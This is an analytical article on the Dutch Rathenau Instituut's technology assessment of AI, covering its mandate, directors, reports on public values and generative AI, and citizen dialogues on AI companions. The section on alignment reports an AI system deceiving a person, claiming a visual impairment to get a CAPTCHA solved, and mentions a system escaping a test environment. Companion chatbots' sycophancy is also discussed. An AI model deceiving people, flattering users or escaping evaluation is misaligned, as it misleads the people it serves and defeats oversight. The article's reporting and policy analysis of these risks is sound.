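# The Rathenau Instituut on AI: Dutch technology assessment under Melanie Peters and since

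## The institute, its task and its directors

The Rathenau Instituut is a Dutch public body in The Hague that studies how science and technology affect society and informs parliament about those effects. Its main field is technology assessment, which means studying a technology's effects on society to inform public debate and political decisions. Melanie Peters directed the institute from 2015 until her death on 11 August 2021. Henk de Jong was interim director from October 2021, and Eefje Cuppen has been director since 1 October 2022.

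Under Peters, the institute studied algorithms, robots, big data and virtual reality. Its reports on generative AI (systems that create text, images, sound or code at a user's request) appeared under Cuppen, including a scan of the field in 2023. Peters's staff already knew about generative AI, however. In June 2021, the researcher Mariëtte van Huijstee spoke to journalists and programme makers about AI-generated images, sound and text, according to the Rathenau Instituut's *Annual Report 2021*.

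### Founding and mandate

The institute takes its name from Gerhart Rathenau (1911–1989), a physicist who ran the physics laboratory of the electronics company Philips. In the late 1970s he chaired a committee on the social consequences of micro-electronics. According to the Rathenau Instituut's *Werkprogramma 2015* (2014), the committee's recommendations included a systematic study of what technology means for society. Wim Deetman, then education minister, founded the Nederlandse Organisatie voor Technologisch Aspectenonderzoek (NOTA) for that purpose in 1986. It became the Rathenau Instituut in 1994.

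The institute says that cabinet and parliament gave it its task. A ministerial decree sets out that task, the Ministerie van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap's *Instellingbesluit Rathenau Instituut* (2009), which replaced a version from 1994. (*The dutch Rathenau Instituut*, a profile on the website of EPTA, the European network of such institutes, places the task in "our constitution", presumably a translation error.) Under the decree, the institute contributes to public debate and political judgement on questions raised by science and technology, including ethical, social, cultural and legal ones. It serves in particular the two houses of the Dutch parliament and the European Parliament.

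Since 2005 the institute has had a second task, science system assessment, which involves gathering data on how the Dutch research system works and making them accessible. The work on AI belongs mainly to the older task, technology assessment. The institute cannot approve or forbid anything in either role. It may advise politicians, asked or unasked, and they may ignore the advice.

### Who pays and who decides

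The institute had an income of €7.143 million in 2025, including a base grant of €6.021 million from the education ministry, according to the Rathenau Instituut's *Jaarverslag 2025* (2026). Another €1.096 million came from staff secondments and outside projects, whose funders included the EU, ministries and research funders. Costs were €7.267 million, slightly more than income. About 60 people work there, according to the Rathenau Instituut's *Who we are*, compared with 53 in 2014.

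The state pays for most of the institute's work, and much of that work concerns the state, so the decree divides control among several parties. The institute has no legal personality and falls administratively under the Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences (KNAW), which employs the staff, passes on the grant and must safeguard the institute's independence on content. The academy is also part of the research system that the institute studies. An evaluation committee asked for firmer guarantees on this point, and the minister tightened the rules in 2009. Until then, the academy and the WRR, the government's scientific council for long-term policy, nominated the members of the institute's board. Now the board nominates its own members, and the minister appoints them after consulting the academy and the WRR. Members serve at most two terms of four years, and the minister can dismiss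 them early only for serious reasons. The academy appoints the director but needs the board's agreement. If the academy and the institute disagree over the institute's independence, either can take the dispute to the minister, who may appoint a mediator whose advice binds both.

The board chooses the institute's subjects in a work programme, which it adopts every two years after consulting the academy, the WRR, the minister and other organisations. The minister adds a written position and sends both documents to the two houses of parliament. The decree gives the minister no power to remove a topic, but the institute must explain in its yearly report how it dealt with comments from the minister and members of parliament. The budget is less protected than the agenda, because the board discusses the size of the grant with the minister each year and the academy can refuse the institute's budget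 if it gives reasons.

The institute has chosen to limit outside funding to 20% on top of its base grant. In 2025 the share was 18%, up from 14% in 2024. Before accepting such a project, staff check whether it fits the tasks in the decree and whether the institute will be free to publish the results. The freedom to publish probably matters more, since some of the clients are ministries.

The Rathenau Instituut recently agreed with the ministry that its programme lines would run for six years, with a check every two years on whether they need adjusting. Six sounding-board groups have also recently replaced the single council that advised on the whole programme. A board member chairs each group, which includes "critical friends" from outside.

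### Public values, and what they do to a technical question

The institute's researchers judge digital technology by its effect on public values, which are the things a society considers important and in need of systematic protection, such as privacy, equal treatment and autonomy. This approach rests on a premise that the Rathenau Instituut stated in its self-evaluation for 2017–2022, that developing and using science and technology always involves power and values.

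As an example of the institute's approach, suppose a municipality has more benefit files than its staff can inspect and uses an algorithm to pick out the risky ones. An engineer would want to know how many of the selected files contain fraud. The institute's researchers would also want to know whether the algorithm selects one group of residents more than others, what personal data it uses, and whether people under inspection can find out why they were selected, since an algorithm that is good at finding fraud can still do badly on all of these.

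*Algoritmes afwegen* ("Weighing algorithms"; Hamer, Lemmens and Kool, 2022) examined profiling of this kind at the tax service, municipal services and benefit agencies. The interior ministry commissioned the study, which came out in May 2022, during De Jong's interim term. A message to parliament of the same title (Rathenau Instituut, 2022), a short note with findings for members, explained that self-learning systems make matters worse because they adjust their own code, which makes them harder to explain and discrimination harder to detect. The researchers concluded that agencies wishing to use profiling must take measures to protect human rights, but did not call for a ban.

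Half a year later, under Cuppen, the institute returned to the subject before a budget debate. According to the Rathenau Instituut's *Non-discriminatie bij algoritmes* (2022), politicians expected zero discrimination from the agencies, which could not guarantee it. The note set out options for action. If no system can guarantee zero discrimination, members of parliament have to decide which safeguards would make profiling acceptable to them, even if the software improves.

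A weakness of the term is that the list of values is not fixed. The Rathenau Instituut's *Tekort aan democratische controle over digitalisering* (2019) referred to seven values that digitalisation had put under pressure. In 2018, Peters picked out decent work, security and human dignity. The institute usually bases its lists on the constitution and human rights treaties, which narrows the choice, but its researchers still select which values each report examines.

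### What Peters argued in public

Peters became director on 1 February 2015, according to the Dutch IT magazine Computable. The institute's annual report for 2021 dates her arrival to the end of 2015, but the earlier date is more likely because the board announced her appointment in December 2014.

Peters thought that people gave in to technology too easily. In an interview for the Rathenau Instituut's *Annual Report 2016*, she described a sense of resignation among policymakers, politicians and the public, who felt they had to accept whatever came. "We are society," she answered, and society could decide how to use science and technology. She returned to this in the *Annual report 2019*, writing that members of the American Congress had known too little to question Facebook's founder Mark Zuckerberg critically in 2018. She argued that politicians had to learn to ask better questions, the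 most important being what kind of society people want to live in.

Peters often argued from the institute's own history. Gerhart Rathenau had helped to start PC-privé, a scheme that brought computers into people's homes in the 1980s. In the institute's *Annual report 2015* she credited him with the Netherlands' continuing advantage in computing, though she gave no figures. She proposed a similar scheme for robots, and coding lessons in schools.

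She criticised government and business more sharply. In the foreword to *Opwaarderen* ("upgrading", 2017), a study for the Senate by Kool, Timmer and colleagues, she wrote that government, regulators, companies and society were not yet equipped for the questions that digitalisation raised, and that privacy, equal treatment, autonomy and human dignity suffered as a result. She told Computable, in an interview about the report, that governments mostly fined the big platforms afterwards but should talk to them early about the public values the companies could help to realise. Uber, for instance, knew where cars were needed and could help to plan sustainable transport. If a company would not take responsibility, she wanted authorities to use existing law, as Amsterdam did when it invoked public order against Airbnb.

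Peters drew on her time at Shell, where the staff knew more than anyone about the substances they made and therefore had a duty to inform and protect others. She thought software developers had the same duty, because legislators cannot write the next innovation into a law in advance. Government remained responsible for protecting the values themselves. She admitted she did not know whether the platforms wanted this role. Her proposal is weak on this point, because early talks do little to restrain a company whose income depends on the data in question.

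Her answer included new rights. In *Wanted*, an article that opened a series on decent digitisation, Peters repeated two that the institute had proposed in 2017, a right to meaningful contact and a right not to be manipulated, coached or tracked. She applied them flexibly. In the Computable interview she defended a right not to be monitored, then praised Stratumseind, a nightlife street in Eindhoven where local authorities combine video, sound and social media data to anticipate incidents. Faces were unrecognisable in the images, and she considered privacy safe, though a stricter defender of the right would object that visitors were still being observed.

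She also wanted people with opposing interests in the same conversation. In 2017 the institute asked experts how a digital society could stay civilised, and *Beschaafde Bits* ("Civilised bits"; Hamer and Kool, 2018) collected the seventeen replies. Both the Dutch police and Amnesty International contributed to the chapter on controlling algorithms. Peters wrote in the foreword that it was high time to work out together how to deal with digitalisation. In the 2016 interview she had urged scientists who take part in public debate to make allowance for interests and emotions as well as facts.

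### How the institute worked in her term

Under Peters, the institute set up a programme board in 2015 with people from business, journalism and civil society organisations. A year later the board had 25 members and advised on the choice of subjects. In 2016 Peters split the two research departments into six teams that worked project by project. She said in the institute's annual report for that year that this made it more agile and kept knowledge in-house when staff left. Dialogue was a large part of the work by 2021, the year she died, when the institute held 31 dialogue sessions and produced 13 reports and eight messages to parliament.

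The institute had already used consultation for its 2015–2016 programme, which it completed before Peters took over. Staff talked to members of parliament, held focus groups with citizens and opened an online ideas box.

The institute's board and staff made larger claims about her influence in their tribute, *In Memoriam Melanie Peters*. They wrote that her leadership enabled "a tremendous leap forward" and that collaboration became a recurring theme in research and working methods. They also recalled her saying "We have to talk to each other", by which they said she meant that people should say what needed to be said, in a fiery discussion if necessary. They had just lost their director, so the tribute is better evidence of what they valued in her than of how much the institute improved.

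### The succession

De Jong started two months later, on 11 October 2021. He came from PBLQ, a consultancy that helps public bodies with digitisation, and had earlier been city manager of Amsterdam. The Rathenau Instituut announced at the time that the academy had appointed him for six months, but he stayed for almost a year. His job also included drawing up a profile for a permanent director together with the staff.

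Cuppen was professor of governance of sustainability at Leiden University and kept that post for one day a week. The boards of the institute and the academy chose her jointly. When the Rathenau Instituut presented her, its chair, Maria Henneman, pointed to Cuppen's research on how involving citizens and interested parties brings a wider range of values and knowledge into decisions. Peters had argued for a similar approach, and Cuppen has continued to do so. In the foreword to the 2025 annual report, she and Henneman announced that the institute would spend 2026, its fortieth year, returning to Gerhart Rathenau's original idea that citizens should have a say in what technology does to society.

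## Literature studies of AI and public values, 2017 to 2023

Much of the institute's work on AI starts with researchers collecting the scientific literature, laws and policy papers on a technology. They then discuss these with experts and work out which public values are at stake. Two such studies, published in 2017 under Peters, covered digital technology broadly. A third, on generative AI, followed in December 2023 under Cuppen.

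### Gaps in the protection of public values

*Opwaarderen* began with a Senate motion. On 23 September 2014, during a debate on privacy and the intelligence services, Senator Gerkens of the Socialist Party asked the government to have the Rathenau Instituut investigate whether the Netherlands needed a committee on the ethics of digitisation. In *Urgent Upgrade*, the study's English edition, Kool, Timmer and colleagues (2017) read the motion as a sign of a broader worry that Dutch institutions could not cope with the ethical problems of digital technology.

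The researchers picked eight fields of technology, among them robotics, biometrics and AI, and searched the scientific literature for the social and ethical issues in each. They also looked at how the Netherlands had dealt with biotechnology, computing, medical research and animal experiments over the previous half-century. This gave them a list of the parties that normally protect public values, from human rights bodies and scientists to campaign groups, ministries and regulators. They then reviewed documents on activities up to October 2016 to see who was working on which issue.

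The researchers described many digital services as a loop. A device or website collects data about people, software sorts them into profiles, and the service acts on the result, for instance by changing a price or a news feed. Collecting data mainly threatens privacy, profiling threatens equal treatment, and acting on the profile threatens people's autonomy. The loop can also reinforce its own predictions. If software sends extra police to a neighbourhood, they record more offences there, and the new figures lead the software to predict still more crime there.

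Dutch protections were strongest for data collection. Privacy had its own laws, a regulator that could impose fines, and campaign groups such as Bits of Freedom. Human dignity, autonomy and control over technology were much less well protected. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, the national contact point for discrimination, had not discussed the effects of technology in its strategic plan, and no established Dutch campaign group was raising the subject of AI. Advisory bodies had already put most of these issues before politicians, so ignorance was not the main problem. The Rathenau Instituut alone had carried out more than 20 studies on digitisation, but few of the advisory bodies' warnings had become policy.

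Kool and colleagues proposed a working group of several ministries to draw up a government position, stronger regulators that agree on who supervises what, and regular debates in both houses of parliament. They also wanted a national public debate and a "Digitisation Agreement", in which businesses, government and civil society would commit to specific duties, much as more than forty parties had done in the Dutch Energy Agreement. They thought a committee would not solve the problem, because ministries and companies could leave difficult issues with it and wait. They also thought new laws were not always necessary. The transport inspectorate, for example, had used existing rules to ban UberPop, a taxi service whose drivers had no taxi licence.

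An advisory institute has an interest in whether parliament sets up another advisory body, and the researchers acknowledged that the Rathenau Instituut was part of the system they were studying. Their argument is still fair, because if there was plenty of advice but little action, more advice was unlikely to help. The evidence is a bigger limitation. Documents show which organisations had taken up an issue, but not how many Dutch people had suffered from discriminatory software, and the example of biased software in the courts came from the United States. A follow-up, *Directed digitalisation* (Kool, Dujso and van Est, 2018), found that the country had become more aware of the effects of digitisation since the study came out in February 2017, but that government and companies still had work to do.

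### Two new rights

Kool and colleagues also called briefly for a new fundamental right to human contact in care. Van Est and Gerritsen (2017) make the full argument in *Human rights in the robot age*, a report for the parliamentary assembly of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU. The Council's Oviedo Convention of 1997 protects human dignity in biology and medicine, and most debate about it had concerned technology that works inside the body. An assembly committee wanted to know what robots, AI and similar technologies meant for human rights.

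The study examined six applications: self-driving cars, care robots, e-coaches (programs that advise people on their behaviour), AI that sorts people into groups, AI in courts, and virtual and augmented reality. It assessed them against the rights in the European Convention on Human Rights, relying mainly on documents from international organisations. It did not claim to cover every technology or every right.

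They found that existing law left people poorly protected against automated discrimination. EU data protection law restricted fully automated decisions that seriously affect someone and gave people a right to contest them. But people cannot contest what they do not notice, and someone who pays a higher price online rarely knows that others paid less. The law usually did not apply if the company had not identified the person. ProPublica journalists faced a related difficulty in the United States, where some car insurers charged much more in minority neighbourhoods than in other areas with similar accident costs. The industry denied discriminating by race and withheld crucial data, so outsiders could not establish the reason for the difference.

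Other gaps were narrower. Liability for a car accident is fairly clear when a human drives, but much less clear when the car drives itself for part of the journey and the human has to take over. The study cited a 2016 finding that there was no empirical reason yet for strong concern about "filter bubbles", in which software shows people only news that suits them.

One of the two rights they proposed, the right not to be measured, analysed or coached, builds on the older privacy right to be let alone. They argue that governments weigh privacy against security or economic interests one case at a time, and that privacy usually loses, so little of it is left after enough decisions. When Dutch consumers worried about shops tracking their phones over Wi-Fi, for example, two members of the government answered that people could switch off their phones.

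The other is a right to meaningful human contact, which the authors linked to the right to family life. They started from the demand for "meaningful human control" of autonomous weapons and drew on research into solitary confinement and care for the elderly. In elderly care, some researchers believe robots cannot make up for missing human company. The authors thought the right might also apply outside care, for instance in raising children.

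Peters wrote in the preface that the institute argued for two new human rights, but in their recommendations van Est and Gerritsen more cautiously asked the Council of Europe to clarify how far existing rights already include these protections. This leaves open the hardest question, which is what exceptions a right not to be measured needs, since without any it would rule out a census or a speed camera.

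The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe responded quickly, unanimously adopting *Technological convergence, artificial intelligence and human rights* (2017) on 28 April 2017, about two weeks before the Rathenau Instituut published the report. The assembly proposed guidelines on recognising both rights, but limited the right to human contact to elderly and disabled people in care, who should be able to choose a person over a robot. It did not take up the report's main recommendation, a convention on human rights in the robot age. It later called for an international convention on AI, according to Agence Europe's *Parliamentary Assembly of Council of Europe calls for international convention*, though this may have been unrelated to the institute's work.

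### What people use generative AI for, and what it puts at risk

In 2023 the interior ministry, which had also commissioned *Opwaarderen*, wanted an overview of generative AI. The Rathenau Instituut published *Generative AI* in Dutch in December 2023 and in English in March 2024 as a Rathenau Scan, its short report format for emerging technologies. The researchers searched scientific databases for work on the social and ethical risks of generative AI and language models, read reports from outside academia, held workshops and interviewed eight experts. Most of the experts specialised in law, ethics or public policy, and none worked for a company that builds the models. Two had been involved in *Opwaarderen*, Lambèr Royakkers as a co-author and Jeroen van den Hoven as a member of its supervisory committee.

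The researchers distinguished four roles for generative AI. It can be a learning tool, for looking up information or getting help with homework, and a production tool, for making text, pictures or music. It can be a problem solver, for example in the search for new medicines, where there are between 10²³ and 10⁶³ possible molecules. People also use it for the experience of talking to it. This last role includes bots that imitate a dead relative and AI companions such as Replika, which are chatbots marketed as a substitute friend, partner or therapist.

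This division is useful because each role can fail in a different way. A student may learn nothing from a correct summary. A problem solver must above all be right, and people need to be able to trace how it reached its answer. A companion can be pleasant and still be bad for the person who talks to it.

The researchers put the risks in three groups. The first, safety, includes privacy, discrimination, false information and misuse by criminals. Cloning a voice, for instance, took about two minutes of recorded speech in 2021 and only a few seconds by the time of the scan. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had said that it could not yet always delete or correct personal data in its models on request.

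Human-centredness concerns what the technology does to people's own development. Someone who has never written an essay from start to finish may not learn to improve one that a chatbot has drafted. People who get used to a companion with endless patience may become worse at dealing with other people. The researchers mostly raised these effects as questions, since there was little evidence either way. (The institute later put the subject of AI companions to citizens.)

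Under justice, the researchers asked who benefits and who bears the burdens. Much of the training data came from writers and artists who had not agreed to its use, and poorly paid workers read shocking material to make the models more polite. Training also takes a lot of electricity; the researchers' figures ranged from 433 megawatt-hours for BLOOM, an open model, to 1,287 for OpenAI's GPT-3.

The researchers saw a threat to democracy in all of this. Generative AI makes disinformation easy to produce, and someone could use it to flood a public consultation with fake submissions. A few companies also decide which values to build into their models. Universities often cannot afford to train such models themselves and have limited access to the training data, so they struggle to check the companies' claims. Much of the list resembles the one from 2017, and the researchers thought generative AI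 mainly made known problems worse. The risks to copyright and to the independence of science had played little part in earlier policy.

### Discrimination, from training data to the law

Discrimination is an example of how the technical and legal problems connect. Developers train a language model on enormous quantities of text, much of it from the internet, and the model learns which words are likely to follow each other. It also picks up the prejudices and gaps in that text. For example, there are more medical data about men than about women, and fewer web pages in small languages than in large ones.

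Developers try to correct bias in language models by filtering the training data and having people rate the models' answers. According to the researchers, careful filtering was only possible with smaller datasets, so no developer could guarantee that a generative AI system would not discriminate. Bias can also spread further than in older software. A biased recruitment program affects applicants, but companies build many applications on one language model, and the same bias can appear in all of them.

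The scan appeared while the EU was completing the AI Act, which sets duties for AI systems according to their risk. The act brings human rights into product safety law, under which a product must meet certain standards before it can go on sale. Such standards work well for a phone, because an inspector can measure its radiation and compare the result with a limit, but discrimination has no such unit of measurement. Methods for detecting bias start from different ideas of fairness, so the same program can pass one test and fail another. A recruitment program might, for example, select the same share of men and women but make more mistakes about one group than the other.

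The Rathenau Instituut therefore asked when the risk of discrimination is low enough to be acceptable, and to whom. The researchers did not answer this, but expected that standards organisations and courts would do so in practice, and urged politicians and citizens to stay involved. Their warning is reasonable, because a committee that writes technical standards has no democratic mandate to decide how much discrimination a society should tolerate. But they gave members of parliament neither a maximum acceptable risk nor a procedure for setting one. The closest they came was to suggest permits, which would require a regulator to approve a system in advance, or compulsory consultation of the regulator for high-impact applications.

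### Five courses of action and a call for restraint

The researchers gave the government five courses of action:

- make it possible to take harmful applications off the market;
- make sure that the law can keep up;
- invest in international AI policy;
- set an ambitious agenda for socially responsible generative AI;
- encourage public debate on whether generative AI is desirable.

The legal proposals are the most detailed. EU law gives extra protection to data on subjects such as health and political opinions, and the researchers suggested extending it to data about moods, speech, faces and bodies. They presented politicians with a choice between a copyright law that is friendly to AI and one that protects creators. They also wanted regulators to have enough money and expertise to enforce existing rules.

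The scan's plans for alternatives to the big companies look inadequate given its own figures. It gave GPT-NL, a Dutch language model for which the economic affairs ministry had provided €13.5 million, as an example of public investment. It also estimated that training a model with the computing power the big companies use would cost around $100 million. A smaller model could still be useful in Dutch schools and hospitals, but it would not reduce the companies' control over the most capable systems.

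New policy takes years. In the Rathenau Instituut's *Risks of generative AI necessitate restraint in use*, research coordinator Linda Kool said that until policy had an effect, every citizen and organisation had to ask whether they could use the technology responsibly. This is milder than the title suggests, because the institute did not ask anyone to stop using ChatGPT, although the scan mentions researchers who had called for that. The institute also gave no test that a school or company could use to decide when not to use the technology.

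### Alignment and existential risk

The researchers discussed the possibility that AI could threaten humanity's survival only briefly, in a box. Some experts, they explained, see generative AI as a step towards artificial general intelligence, meaning systems that do so many tasks so well that they can act with great autonomy. Such systems might carry out large operations in pursuit of goals that neither developers nor users intended, a danger that experts call the alignment problem. Other experts consider this speculative and a distraction from existing harms such as bias and disinformation, and the researchers did not take a side.

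They returned to the subject in the chapter on risks, with an example of deception. An AI system had to get past a CAPTCHA, a visual puzzle websites use to keep out bots. It persuaded a person to solve the puzzle by claiming to have a visual impairment. They wrote that cases like this explain why some people fear that the long-term danger is existential.

There is a good case for this even-handed treatment. The ministry wanted an overview of the whole field, and the experts did disagree. An institute that serves every party in parliament would be less useful if it took sides on a forecast it could not check. Several of its proposals also make sense to both camps, including more research into how the models work and powers to remove dangerous applications.

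The treatment is nevertheless too brief for a reader to judge which camp is right. The researchers reported what each side believes but few of its reasons. They did not explain why training might give a system unwanted goals, or what evidence would make the danger seem more or less likely. They also used "alignment" in two senses. In the description of how developers build a model, it means having people rate answers so that the model produces less offensive text, while in the box it means preventing unintended goals. A member of parliament could easily conclude that having people rate answers also prevents unintended goals.

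The gap matters for policy because a system with unwanted goals could do harm before it reaches the market, for instance by breaking out of a test environment while its developer is still evaluating it. Rules about products on sale, such as the power to take an application off the market, offer little protection against that, and the scan did little to help policymakers prepare for it.

### How the technical judgements have aged

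The researchers concluded that generative AI was not yet good enough for important processes such as medical diagnosis. But the evidence was mixed even in 2023. In a footnote they cited a study of neurological symptoms by Nógrádi and colleagues, which suggested that ChatGPT was more likely than a family doctor to make the right diagnosis.

By late 2026 the scan's judgement about accuracy no longer held, but two of its other concerns remain. A hospital needs a way to catch the system's mistakes, and patients from groups that are scarce in the training data may get worse care.

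The researchers also left open how far a statistical system can represent concepts and causes, and wrote that existing tests could not measure abstract reasoning. By late 2026 little doubt remained that such a system could do difficult abstract work, including mathematics, though philosophers can still argue about whether it understands anything.

The judgement that people do not fully understand the models has held up better, because developers still cannot fully trace how a large model reaches an answer.

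Some statements were weak from the start. The researchers repeated an estimate that GPT-4 had between 1.75 trillion and a quintillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The upper figure is more than 500,000 times the lower one, so the estimate is almost useless. They also wrote that a model learns from new data during inference, the phase in which people use the finished model, but ordinary use does not change its parameters. Neither slip affects the conclusions about public values, but both suggest that the draft needed another technical reader.

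A literature review can establish what researchers knew at a certain moment, where they disagreed and which laws applied. It is much less reliable about what a new technology will be able to do, because it depends on existing studies. The Rathenau Instituut acknowledged that there were few studies of generative AI in real use and that most articles tried to predict what would be possible, so its researchers were often collecting expectations. One study of actual use found that live suggestions from an AI system helped customer service staff, especially the less experienced ones. The researchers' questions about values have become outdated more slowly, because improving a model does not settle how much discrimination is acceptable. The legal situation also changed while they were writing. One footnote in the English edition describes the outcome of the AI Act negotiations in December 2023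 but still includes a warning that the whole act could be in jeopardy if there is no agreement that month.

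## Dialogues with citizens and experts, 2025 to 2026

The institute's researchers could learn from the literature which public values generative AI affects, but not how people outside research weigh those values. Under Cuppen, they have therefore also held two series of conversations, one with citizens about their digital future and one with experts about AI in science.

The Rathenau Instituut's *Methodologie bij het rapport 'Hoeveel pixels is een knuffel?'* (2026) argues that debate about digital technology mostly follows current problems, and that technology companies, a small group of experts and civil society organisations do most of the talking. These groups often discuss efficiency, control and predictability, and much less often authenticity or social contact. A literature study cannot easily fill that gap, because it will not find values that nobody has written about.

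The researchers also wanted the dialogues to change how participants think. Like Peters, they objected to the idea that technology is an outside force to which people can only adapt. But participants found it hard to describe a digital future they wanted, according to *Hoeveel pixels is een knuffel?* ("How many pixels is a hug?") (2026), the Rathenau Instituut's report on the first round. They mostly described futures they feared and felt were coming anyway.

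### How the citizen dialogues worked

The interior ministry requested and funds the citizen programme, which has three themes: social relations, democratic society and the living environment. The institute visits four provinces for each theme, covering all twelve by the end. The programme runs from February 2024 to February 2027, according to EPTA's *Multi-year dialogue programme on the digital society*, with most of the dialogues from 2025 onwards.

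The two panels on social relations met in Groningen on 2 November 2024 and in Rotterdam on 1 February 2025, with 48 people each. In November 2025 about 50 people from Friesland and Flevoland took part in a panel for a later theme.

The research agency Motivaction recruited the participants for the first two panels from its own database and through social media. It looked for people of different ages and political preferences, from both town and country. It also asked candidates how they used digital technology and what they expected of the future, because people from different backgrounds do not necessarily hold different opinions. Cuppen's earlier research was one source for this point.

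Participants sat at six tables of eight, each with a facilitator from the institute. Before discussing technology, they worked in pairs to choose the values that mattered most to them in love, friendship, family life and mourning. A printed list of values helped anyone who found it hard to put an intuition into words. The participants then walked round a small exhibition of existing, emerging and invented technology, with film clips, short video talks and devices to try. Back at their tables, they reconsidered the values they had chosen.

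In the last part, participants wrote down how they expected digital society to look in 2070, and then how they wanted it to look. The two answers often differ, which makes people notice their assumptions. The participants at each table then discussed the next ten to fifteen years while an artist drew the future they described.

Because not everyone can spare a whole day, the institute also held fourteen shorter sessions at schools, a library, a church community and other places, some of them with groups of people with a mild intellectual disability. For a session with women from migrant families at a Rotterdam community centre, staff translated the cards with values into Turkish. Language was still a barrier, and several of the women interpreted.

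The institute says about 130 people attended these sessions. Together with the two panels, that gives the total of about 230 that it reported to the cabinet. But the group sizes on a map in the report add up to at least 194, including 133 school pupils. If the map is right, about 290 people took part in total, and almost half of them were pupils.

Facilitators wrote up the conversations immediately afterwards. The researchers combined these accounts with the drawings and the participants' own notes. They analysed the panels and local sessions together because they wanted to collect as many different views as possible, not estimate how common each one was. The design suits that purpose because people in a long conversation can explain why they dislike AI companions, for example, and hear what others at the table think of their reasons, whereas a survey might record only the dislike.

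However, the institute also chose the list of values and the exhibits, and an exhibition about ethical questions may itself make people more worried. Four panel members, two teachers and three contacts at partner organisations checked the draft findings and could correct misquotations, but they could not correct for any effect of the exhibition.

In an interim assessment in September 2026, the project leader, Willemine Willems, told van Trigt (2026), in *Burgerdialogen tonen ongemak over digitale toekomst*, that there was a lot of unease and resistance. That fairly describes the mood in the first report, but the dialogues cannot show how many Dutch people share it.

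### Why participants objected to AI companions

Many participants valued digital technology in their social lives when it connected them with other people. One woman often stayed on the phone with friends and family in Turkey until one in the morning. A participant with a mild intellectual disability had met a girlfriend on a dating site for people with similar disabilities, after users of an ordinary site had called the participant "elephant" and "hippo". Some participants hoped to visit friends as a hologram once they could no longer travel.

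Participants were more hesitant about practising with a chatbot. It might help someone rehearse a difficult conversation, but they wondered whether people could learn this better from each other.

AI companions caused discomfort and indignation among participants. They thought that people need relationships with other people to live with dignity, and that both sides in such relationships have feelings and experiences to share, while a machine only simulates them. Several of the values they had chosen before seeing any technology, such as authenticity, therefore seemed entirely missing from relationships with AI companions.

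Companion chatbots tend to agree with their users (sycophancy), and users need not fear that the companion will criticise them or leave. Participants also worried that over years of such contact, people could become dependent on this and forget how to deal with contradiction, grief or a friend who needs care. The institute had raised a similar question in its 2023 scan of generative AI.

The argument about reciprocity does not depend on evidence of harm, because someone could still hold that the relationship was false even if every user of a companion were happy. For the same reason, the argument does not show that companions hurt anyone. The fear about lost social skills is a prediction that research could confirm or refute, but so far there is little evidence. The institute acknowledged that research on how chatbots affect children's cognitive, social and emotional development was still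 limited.

The Rathenau Instituut probably gave too little attention to the case for AI companions. It cited studies in which some users preferred a virtual friend to their real ones, or a therapy bot to a human therapist, but it held no session specifically for people who use companions. For someone who is housebound or has been bullied, the alternative to a chatbot may be no company at all. Respecting people's dignity also normally includes respecting the company they choose, at least if they are adults.

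Some participants liked the idea that a person could record a speech and a hologram for their own funeral, because the words would be that person's own. But they objected to a bot that imitates a dead relative for years, and wanted a right to "digital mortality", so that people keep their privacy and control over their data after death.

### The rules they wanted, and the problem of loneliness

Many participants thought government regulation was necessary to protect users' privacy, autonomy, wellbeing and safety. They were strictest about therapy chatbots and bots that imitate the dead. They thought developers should have to test whether these bots work, and that people should get them only under professional supervision, not as a commercial product. They also wanted people to use therapy chatbots only temporarily, and the chatbots to follow methods that therapists have shown to be effective.

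They did not expect rules to solve the underlying problem. They argued that it is no surprise that artificial companions attract people in a society with growing loneliness and mental pressure, so the government should also do something about the loneliness. This is a strong point, because a ban could take away the chatbot and leave its user as lonely as before.

The institute used the conversations in early 2026, before it had published the full report, in a memorandum for the new cabinet of Rob Jetten. In the Rathenau Instituut's *Naar een beter digitaal Nederland* ("Towards a better digital Netherlands"), the researchers called for extra legal protection for users of chatbots that simulate human relationships, and pointed to several gaps in existing law:

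- The GDPR, the EU's privacy law, has not stopped companies from collecting intimate data in practice, and no law protects a person's privacy after death.
- The AI Act requires companies to tell people that they are talking to a machine, which does not help users of companions, because they already know.
- It is unclear whether regulators can act against sycophancy and addictive design.
- Psychologists, doctors and makers of medical software must meet strict requirements that do not apply to companions, therapy apps or bots that imitate the dead.

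The last gap already has consequences, as the Dutch data protection authority found that chatbot apps for friendship and mental health often failed to recognise users in crisis. The researchers also warned that the Digital Omnibus, an EU package proposed in November 2025 to simplify digital law, would weaken and delay some existing protections.

In the June report, the institute went further and recommended rules to limit the commercialisation of intimate relationships. It drew a comparison with biotechnology, where the law protects human dignity in general as well as each person's rights, and bars companies from turning human material into a business model. The institute argued that love, friendship and mourning deserve similar protection. It also recommended enforcing existing law more strongly, helping citizens use new technology responsibly, and acting on loneliness.

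The comparison with biotechnology explains why consent might not be enough, since people are not allowed to sell a kidney even if they want to. But it does not show where the limit should be. Dating sites and therapists also earn money from love and grief, and the participants did not object to dating sites. A law would have to distinguish a paid companion from a paid introduction, and perhaps also from a general chatbot used as a friend. The institute has not yet drafted such a rule.

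The memorandum also presented, as an outcome of the dialogues, the claim that AI companions harm human dignity. The dialogues can show that participants believed this and why, but it is up to parliament to decide whether their reasons justify restricting what other people may use.

### Three futures for AI in science

The institute's project on generative AI in science ran from June 2025 to October 2026, according to EPTA's *AI and Science*. Researchers were already using the technology widely, but Dutch institutions had thought little about where it should lead. Ad Valvas' *Rathenau Institute warns against irresponsible use of AI in science* (2026) reported that the institute had also called for guidelines, because misuse could undermine the reliability of science and trust in it.

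The Rathenau Instituut's researchers used backcasting, a foresight method that starts from a desired future and works back to the steps needed to reach it. Participants describe the kind of science they want by 2040, rather than predicting what AI will probably do to it, and then ask who would have to change what. Some steps may prove sensible in every future, which makes them safer choices now.

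The researchers interviewed experts, studied documents and attended meetings elsewhere. They grouped their findings into three possible futures, which they tested at a workshop on 1 December 2025. The Rathenau Instituut's *Beleidsinterventies voor wenselijke inzet van GenAI in het wetenschapssysteem van de toekomst* (2026) describes these futures for a follow-up meeting.

In "accelerating science", novelty and speed come first. Every researcher has a "research twin", an AI system that has learned from the researcher's own work and the literature of the field. It searches for hypotheses and goes through possible solutions far faster than a person could. People still choose the problems and judge the results. The best argument for this future is that patients and others would benefit sooner from new knowledge. Harmful effects would also arrive sooner and be harder to predict, and researchers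 would sometimes have to accept predictions that work without a full theory of why they do.

In "Shared science", research is open to everyone. AI translates between languages and disciplines, and citizens collect data, interpret results and even train models, which communities and public organisations own together. Research could then draw on knowledge that universities now miss, and no single company would control the tools. At the follow-up meeting, however, experts pointed out that fundamental research as it exists today would have no place in this future.

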